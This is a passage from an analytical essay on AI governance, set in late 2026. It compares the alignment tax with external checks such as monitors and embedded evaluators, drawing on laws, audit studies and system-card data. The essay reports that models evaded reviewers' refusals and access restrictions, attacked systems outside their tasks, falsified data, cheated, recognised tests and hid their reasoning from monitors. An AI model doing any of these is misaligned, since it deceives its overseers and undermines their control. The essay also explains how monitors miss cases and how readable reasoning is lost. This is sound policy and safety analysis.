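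The Act also applies to rivals in any country if they offer their models in the EU. But its duties concern models that a developer puts on the EU market, and they may not cover a model used only internally, such as the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face incident.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, so the state can enforce promises that were previously voluntary. A developer can respond by promising less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. OpenAI can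 probably drop those additional practices without breaking the law.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an external check directly. Annual audits are still infrequent for this industry, because a developer that releases a model every three months could release several between audits. They also can't replace daily monitoring of what agents do. California also passed legislation on AI auditing in 2026. How much any auditing law protects depends on whether developers must commission an audit, who selects the auditor and who pays.

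The EU Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't set a minimum coverage for monitors or a deadline for a person to read a serious alert. A developer could send fewer alerts to people, or switch to a weaker monitor, and probably still comply with all three laws unless its published framework ruled that out.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would place federal duties on developers that use their own models internally. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, a developer would have to publish how it reviews risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These are again reporting duties, but they cover the internal work where the incidents of 2026 began. InfoCom reports that the bill would also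 make developers submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators were drafting another bill that would let the commerce secretary order safety tests before a release.

The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its auditing terms go further than SB 53's. But no court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation, and only if the breach became known. The accord also applies only to its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI but no Chinese developer.

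### Why rivals can't simply agree

If both firms in the example would be better off with the monitor, they could agree to keep it. This is risky under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four concerns: companies might restrict output, fix prices, divide up a market or exchange commercially sensitive information.

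Some agreements raise this problem more than others. Sharing reports of safety incidents is probably the easiest to defend. A promise that everyone will run a costly monitor could raise prices, and an agreed pause in development looks a lot like a restriction on output. In the example, the agreement would raise each firm's profit by $50,000 a month. A competition authority has good reason to suspect a deal that raises rivals' profits, although here the gain comes from preventing failures.

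Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from collaborating, even if they would win it. In the guidelines they used until 2024, American authorities acknowledged that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. He proposes new guidance, and legislation modelled on existing arrangements for sharing information and doing joint research.

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government consider an antitrust exemption for such work, but Lehane thought it unnecessary. Lehane gave no details of the framework, so it is hard to judge whether it would raise antitrust problems. A law that imposes the same duty on every company avoids most of the antitrust problem,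 because firms that obey the same law haven't made a deal with each other.

### Inspectors inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of Amodei's two essays, proposed on 12 September 2026 that companies take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

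Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

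Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to argue that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He said big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience.

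He is right that they can't read everything. If each of the six spent 120 hours a month reading transcripts at ten minutes apiece, they would get through 4,320, about 1% of what Anthropic's offline monitoring system flags. But checking whether a monitor is running takes far less work than doing its job. Suppose a company claims that a monitor reads every action. An evaluator could draw 300 actions at random from the full log and look for the monitor's verdict on each. If none is missing, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that coverage is above 99%. The sample has to come from the complete log, so this needs someone with inside access. Judging the quality of the verdicts would take much longer.

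An evaluator also has to be able to publish unwelcome findings. METR did so on 5 November, in reviews that began before the embedded arrangement and were separate from it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

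Readers could not check most of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons come from competition between developers. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see such evidence without publishing it, which would help enforce a rule even if the public learned no more.

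OpenAI moved more slowly. By mid-November it had announced what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators". He thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the rest under the old one.

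The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants, about one in five, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%, so the auditors had missed at least 88% of violations. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit.

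Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. The back-checks alone may explain much of the result. If an auditor falsifies five reports and technicians recheck one plant in five, they have about a 67% chance of revisiting at least one of those plants. Still, the package as a whole shows that auditors report differently when the firm they examine no longer controls their income.

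Auditors can also measure a chimney's soot and compare it with a legal limit, whereas experts can honestly disagree about how risky an AI model is. The Gujarat results apply best to the parts of an AI audit that a second evaluator could measure again, such as a monitor's coverage or the time before a person reads an alert. The evaluator could do this from stored logs, provided the developer is required to keep them.

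METR's arrangement at Anthropic has one of the four features, independent funding. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public bodies. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But Anthropic invited METR, and no second team repeats its work.

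The arrangement with Accenture, the consulting company, is further from the Gujarat model. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, far more than METR has. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when customers trust AI products. That incentive resembles the one in Gujarat, though it doesn't mean Accenture's evaluators will be dishonest. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, and it acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them.

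A central fund would be cheap by the industry's standards. Each developer could pay according to its computing use, and a public body could assign the evaluators and order some back-checks. The difficulty would be protecting developers' secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Moving evaluators between rivals at random would make that problem worse, so the public body would need strict rules about what information they could take with them.

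### Checks before the next model

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities crossed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

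These rules would bind American rivals, but developers in China would escape most of them. Amodei therefore also wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. He argues that a big enough lead would give American companies time to be careful. Trump has used the rivalry with China to argue for lighter rules.

OpenAI has proposed that developers make a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for what its developer plans to do with it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a related plan in which developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and must show that their safeguards are adequate at each one before going further. OpenAI wants the first of these checks to focus on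 monitorability. A developer would then have to stop if its models became too hard to monitor, which would help keep monitoring effective as well as in use.

OpenAI defends the plan by arguing for a common floor, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Under the plan, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help determine when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies can compare their figures fairly only if they test on the same text and count it the same way. OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

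Rodriguez likes the logic of such checkpoints but doubts that today's tests could support them. Astra's testers found that, about half the time, it recognised that it was being tested. They told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A safety case that rests on weak tests would delay every developer equally without making any of them much safer.

By early December, no federal law required any of this. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics thought they did too little. Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and had a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

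Anthropic had meanwhile taken some steps alone. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. InfoCom reports that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the reason, so the delay is a better example of voluntary caution than the pauses that followed OpenAI's incidents. Anthropic also planned to try its own waiting period before using a new frontier model for research on its successors.

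That trial will last 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Anthropic may be starting small. But the common-floor argument would also lead us to expect this gap, because a two-month wait puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too.

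## Whether better alignment withstands a race better than external checks

Promises, laws and inspections are meant to keep developers paying for checks. Developers could instead rely more on alignment and build models that need less checking.

### The alignment tax

Aligning an AI system can also reduce its performance, a loss known as the alignment tax. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, the system loses all of its performance when it is aligned.

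According to an entry on the EA Forum, Christiano distinguished between getting developers to pay the alignment tax, for example by persuading or coordinating them, and reducing the tax through research. Getting developers to pay it is difficult for the same reasons as getting them to keep their monitors, so the hope that alignment will survive a race rests mostly on making the tax small.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax. A performance tax makes the finished model worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money, computing and research time that go into aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release.

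Leike measured the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A company can express the overhead of resampling or monitoring in the same way, so it can compare them directly. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can easily switch to another model.

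AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar distinction between cost, performance and date. It rates training AI to have human values as fairly competitive on cost and very competitive on performance, but slow to get working. If that is right, the main drawback of alignment is delay, which is especially hard for a developer in a race to accept.

### The case for alignment

The developer pays most of the development tax before release and can spread it over everything the model does afterwards. If aligning a model costs $50 million and the model then carries out 5 billion tasks, alignment costs 1 cent per task. A monitor that costs 20 cents per task would cost $1 billion over the same tasks, although one as cheap as the best classifiers might cost no more than the alignment. A small developer whose model handles only 50 million tasks would pay $1 per task for the same alignment.

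By the time a model is released, the developer has already paid to align it. In a price war, the developer has a reason to drop the monitor, because doing so would save 20 cents on the next task. Making the model less aligned would save nothing, unless alignment also makes the model slower or less useful.

Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. He thought aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort. If so, alignment is a smaller share of the cost of a larger model, which favours large developers.

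A deployer also can't switch alignment off before a deadline, as it can a monitor. (The protection is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone with the skill and some computing can retrain.)

Alignment often also makes the product better. People who compared answers to requests from OpenAI's users preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, because GPT-3 hadn't been trained to help them. The alignment tax here is negative, because the developer would want to pay for this kind of alignment even if it didn't care about safety.

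It doesn't work for every safety measure, though. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and two less restricted rivals became more popular. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Still, customers who benefit from a model that does what they ask may gain nothing from its refusal to harm somebody else.

Finally, a better-aligned agent triggers fewer flags from its monitor. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received minor flags on 13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If people had to review each of these flags, they would have 30% less work. The saving on serious alerts would be smaller, because harmless work sets off most of them.

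### What alignment does to the case for a monitor

If alignment makes misbehaviour rarer, it also gives a firm less reason to pay for a monitor:

value of a monitor per task = chance of serious misbehaviour × share of cases it stops × loss per case − cost of the monitor

Suppose an agent does serious harm in one task in 10,000. Each case costs the firm $10,000 and other people another $40,000, and a monitor stops 80% of cases. Better training then cuts the misbehaviour tenfold. (All these figures are invented.)

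| Value per task | Misbehaviour in 1 task in 10,000 | In 1 task in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm, if the monitor costs 20 cents | 60 cents | −12 cents |
| To the firm, if the monitor costs 1 cent | 79 cents | 7 cents |
| To everyone, if the monitor costs 20 cents | $3.80 | 20 cents |

After the improvement, a firm that cares only about its own profit drops the 20-cent monitor even if it has no rivals, although the monitor would still be worth its cost to society as a whole. Under the keep-or-drop rule, the firm would drop the monitor sooner if using it also lost the firm business.

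A cheaper monitor stays worthwhile at much lower rates of misbehaviour. The firm stops gaining from the 20-cent monitor when misbehaviour falls below one task in 40,000, but it would keep the 1-cent monitor until the rate fell below one in 800,000.

If a firm drops its monitor after improving alignment, it loses part of the benefit. Before the improvement, the harm that the monitor fails to stop averages $1.00 per task. After the improvement, harm averages 10 cents per task if the firm keeps the monitor and 50 cents if it doesn't.

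A more effective monitor makes the result worse. If it stopped 95% of cases, the harm that got through would start at 25 cents per task. After the tenfold improvement, the monitor would save the firm only 9.5 cents per task, so the firm would still drop it. The harm would then double to 50 cents, even though the agent misbehaved a tenth as often. In general, dropping a monitor that stops 95% of cases leaves people worse off unless misbehaviour has fallen more than twentyfold.

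Human review also gets worse, because reviewers who see a tenth as many real cases and nearly as many false alarms have less reason to read each alert carefully. Something similar may already be happening with people who watch agents live. Anthropic's staff intervened less often per session as Claude Code got better at hard tasks, which was probably sensible but left fewer people watching.

The loss from each case of misbehaviour can also grow, which makes monitoring more valuable. Firms give more authority to an agent that behaves well, and a more capable agent can do more damage. If misbehaviour becomes a tenth as common but each case causes ten times the loss, the monitor is worth as much as before.

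This may explain why OpenAI extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, even though its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour. OpenAI said the extra monitoring used significant compute, but Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident had made the possible loss look much larger.

### How much better aligned is Astra?

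OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. OpenAI designed the first three tests in the table to provoke misbehaviour and ran them at the models' highest reasoning effort, so misbehaviour should be much rarer in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
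| Attacked a system outside its assignment during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The two office-work rows somewhat support the idea that alignment makes other measures less valuable. The written rules prevented an unintended outcome in almost 11 of every 100 tasks for Sol, but in fewer than one of every 100 for Astra. OpenAI kept the rules on by default, which is easy because they cost so little.

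Greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Without the written rules, Sol had a higher rate of unintended outcomes than the less capable Terra (13.5%) and about the same rate as Luna, the smallest model (19.7%).

The coding simulation is closest to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the last turn, and used a monitor to grade the results. A flag is serious if a reasonable user would strongly object, for instance because the agent deleted cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but with so few cases the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

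A bigger problem with this comparison is that the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to catch a serious case from Astra as one from Sol, the two models would have seriously misbehaved equally often. A gap that large seems unlikely, especially since serious misbehaviour often shows in a model's actions too. The tests that score what the agents did, such as the one with hacking tasks, don't depend on reading the chain of thought, and they show a larger improvement.

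They have a different weakness, which is that Astra often recognises tests. In one experiment by Apollo Research, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra recognised many of its tests. Astra did this less often in the coding simulation, in 9.6% of its runs. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model recognised a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

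The UK's AI Security Institute found a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests had missed. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The Next Web later reported that the institute had compared Astra with Sol, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

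Astra is therefore probably better aligned than Sol in everyday work but possibly worse in at least one dangerous situation. A firm that put a single improved rate into the formula above could easily drop a monitor it still needed.

### How many tasks it takes to trust a model

Before a developer replaces monitoring with alignment, it has to know how often the model misbehaves, and finding out takes monitoring. The 3 ÷ n rule for reviewers' samples applies here as well, because if the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n tasks is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A monitor that misses cases has to read more:

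tasks needed = 3 ÷ (rate to rule out × share of cases the monitor catches)

Showing with 95% confidence that serious misbehaviour happens in fewer than one task in a million requires checking 3 million tasks with a perfect monitor and finding no cases. The number rises to 3.75 million if the monitor catches 80% of cases, and to 6 million if it catches half. If one case turns up, even a perfect monitor has to check about 4.7 million tasks in total.

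A developer whose model handles 10 million tasks a month could read 3 million in nine days. Reading them would cost $600,000 at 20 cents each, and reviewing the false alarms would also take time. A deployer with 100,000 tasks a month would need two and a half years to reach 3 million, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

Astra's coding simulation is far too small for this purpose. It produced no flags in 54,218 tasks at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. Even if the monitor would have caught every case, this shows only that the rate of such misbehaviour is below about one in 18,000.

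The result also applies only to tasks like those the monitor read. A developer would learn little from three million payroll tasks about how the agent behaves when it comes across another company's passwords. Once the developer has the result, it could reasonably monitor only a random sample. It couldn't stop altogether, because customers keep finding new uses for a model and the developer has to restart the count with each new version.

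### The price of readable reasoning

This kind of verification depends on monitors being able to read the model's reasoning, which is harder with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of which are nearly empty. Much of the gap disappears when the two models' reasoning is equally long.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra can solve half of maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol reaches that rate only on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The Institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, although monitors given both its actions and its reasoning did much better than those given only its reasoning.

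When monitorability is lower, a monitor stops a smaller share of cases, so it is worth less, and verifying a model takes more tasks. If alignment improves while monitorability gets worse, a firm has less reason to pay for monitoring and less evidence that it can do without it.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a "monitorability tax", the performance or computing a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. They also found that monitors generally do better when a model writes longer reasoning, which takes more time and money. A developer that trains its model to reason briefly gets a faster, cheaper product, and customers can't tell that its monitors have become less effective.

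In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this tax. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to use shorter reasoning. Another model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was, and the average on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

They then trained the model a second time to undo the damage. For each question, the model wrote several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The training rewarded a chain of thought if it made its own answer more likely than the other chains did, so reasoning that could have led to any answer earned little reward. Training on a monitor's verdicts might teach a model to fool the monitor, and this method doesn't use them.

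| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixed subjects | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition maths | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, giving up a fifth of the savings from shorter reasoning restored more than half of the lost monitorability. On the maths questions, giving up 27.5% of the savings restored only 23.6% of the loss, and shortening the reasoning less in the first place might have worked just as well.

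In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues used the same training on a small coding model that cheated often and seldom revealed it. The cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. This suggests that a developer who wants both better behaviour and better monitorability can train for them together, at least in a small model.

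More efficient designs could increase the tax. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern about recurrent depth, a technique that leaves part of a model's reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited how far Astra relies on it. OpenAI is also quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over what its reasoning reveals.

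OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It hadn't published the limit when it released Astra.

### Alignment work is also exposed to haste

The cost of alignment gives developers a reason to cut it before release, but not after. A company in a rush could use fewer training examples, skip a round of tests or accept a result it would normally investigate. Nobody outside the company would know that alignment training had stopped two weeks early, whereas switching off a monitor at least leaves a gap in the logs.

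Developers have to align each new model, so they face the temptation to cut that work each time. Leike reported that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that OpenAI could later produce a pretty good model within three months by reusing data and code. He didn't expect reuse to keep saving that much time, because sufficiently capable models will need different techniques, including AI help with judging work that people can't easily evaluate.

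GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer version isn't necessarily better aligned. In September 2026, weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI accepted a delay in deployment despite strong competition, which supports the claim that developers will make sacrifices for alignment. But it needed an external check, an audit before release, to find the problem.

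### Can AI do the alignment work?

Automated research could reduce both the development tax and the delay. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one graphics chip, and shared the results.

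The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips, and one person costs $1,200 for eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for their own ideas, covering seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

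An early experiment on a commercial model is more relevant to a race. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet had optimised for this audit, which covered only the ten problems, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

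If this approach works more widely, alignment could become cheap enough that race pressure hardly matters for problems with good tests. It wouldn't help much with problems that have no test, because the agents would have no way to measure their progress. Some failures may appear only after days of work, which makes experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then advance more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

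*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome, which could occur even if no agent sabotages the research. The research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then release a misaligned model, believing it was aligned. Race pressure would presumably make this more likely, because a company that wants to release a model has little reason to keep looking for faults in research that supports releasing it.

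Automated alignment also needs external checks. In Chen and colleagues' study, one monitor reviewed each method's code before it ran, and another read the agents' work afterwards. The monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

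These checks should be easy to afford. Leike notes that AI systems doing alignment research don't compete for customers, so a large performance tax on them may be acceptable. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. A $4-an-hour agent would still be cheap compared with a human researcher if monitoring doubled its cost. Delay would be harder to accept, because it could hold up the next model.

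### Who puts which first

OpenAI puts alignment first and writes that there is "no substitute" for it in a large public release. It values monitoring mainly as a way to learn how models misbehave, and secondarily as an extra layer of defence.

Some critics go further and accept monitoring only as a stopgap, because monitoring software has outages, people get tired of false alarms, and a sufficiently capable misaligned model will eventually find a gap. They still want a lot of monitoring, because developers can use it to detect that alignment has failed. They object when a developer treats each incident as a fault in the monitoring without trying to change the model's underlying tendencies.

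Others are reluctant to rely on alignment because they don't trust the measurements of it. Developers train away the misbehaviour they can see, so their models would seem better aligned every year even if the hidden misbehaviour never decreased. Rodriguez isn't convinced by OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, because it rests on evaluations that Astra could often recognise as tests. People with this view tend to want more outside checks and rules that make every developer pay for them.

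A more pessimistic position is that a developer in a race will pay for little beyond cheap checks, whatever researchers recommend. If so, the most useful work is to make checks so cheap and unobtrusive that nobody bothers to remove them. The 1-cent monitor example supports this. But OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, so at least one leading developer has paid for more than the cheapest checks, though only after a serious incident.

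### Where the claim holds

| | Alignment | External checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly before release, then spread over all use | Computing on every task, and staff time |
| How easily a developer can cut it | Hard in a finished model, easy while training the next one | Easy at any time |
| How easily it can repair the damage | Often takes weeks of retraining | Can switch a monitor back on within hours |
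| What outsiders can see | Everyday behaviour, but not rare failures | Very little, unless an inspector has access to the logs |
| Value to customers | High when the model follows their wishes, low when it protects strangers | High when it catches their errors, low when it causes delay |

Alignment withstands a race better than external checks do when the misbehaviour is common and customers notice it. Competition pushes developers to fix an agent that fakes test results or deletes the wrong files. They can measure the improvement in a few thousand tasks. A rival's lower price gives them no reason to undo it. For problems like these, a company may be right to replace some of its monitoring with better training.

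Better alignment has less of an advantage from one model to the next, because competition puts pressure on training and the developer has to pay for alignment again with each model. Competition is more likely to weaken external checks while a model is in use, but they are easier to restore. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could expand its monitoring within weeks, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to align a model that resists the usual methods.

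Better alignment does not withstand a race better than external checks when the misbehaviour is rare and severe, especially when it harms people other than the customer. Customers can't compare models on something that happens once in a million tasks, so a developer gains no business by preventing it. A developer that did too little to prevent it might not find out for months. Knowing whether prevention has worked requires monitoring millions of tasks, but better everyday behaviour gives the developer a reason to drop that monitoring.
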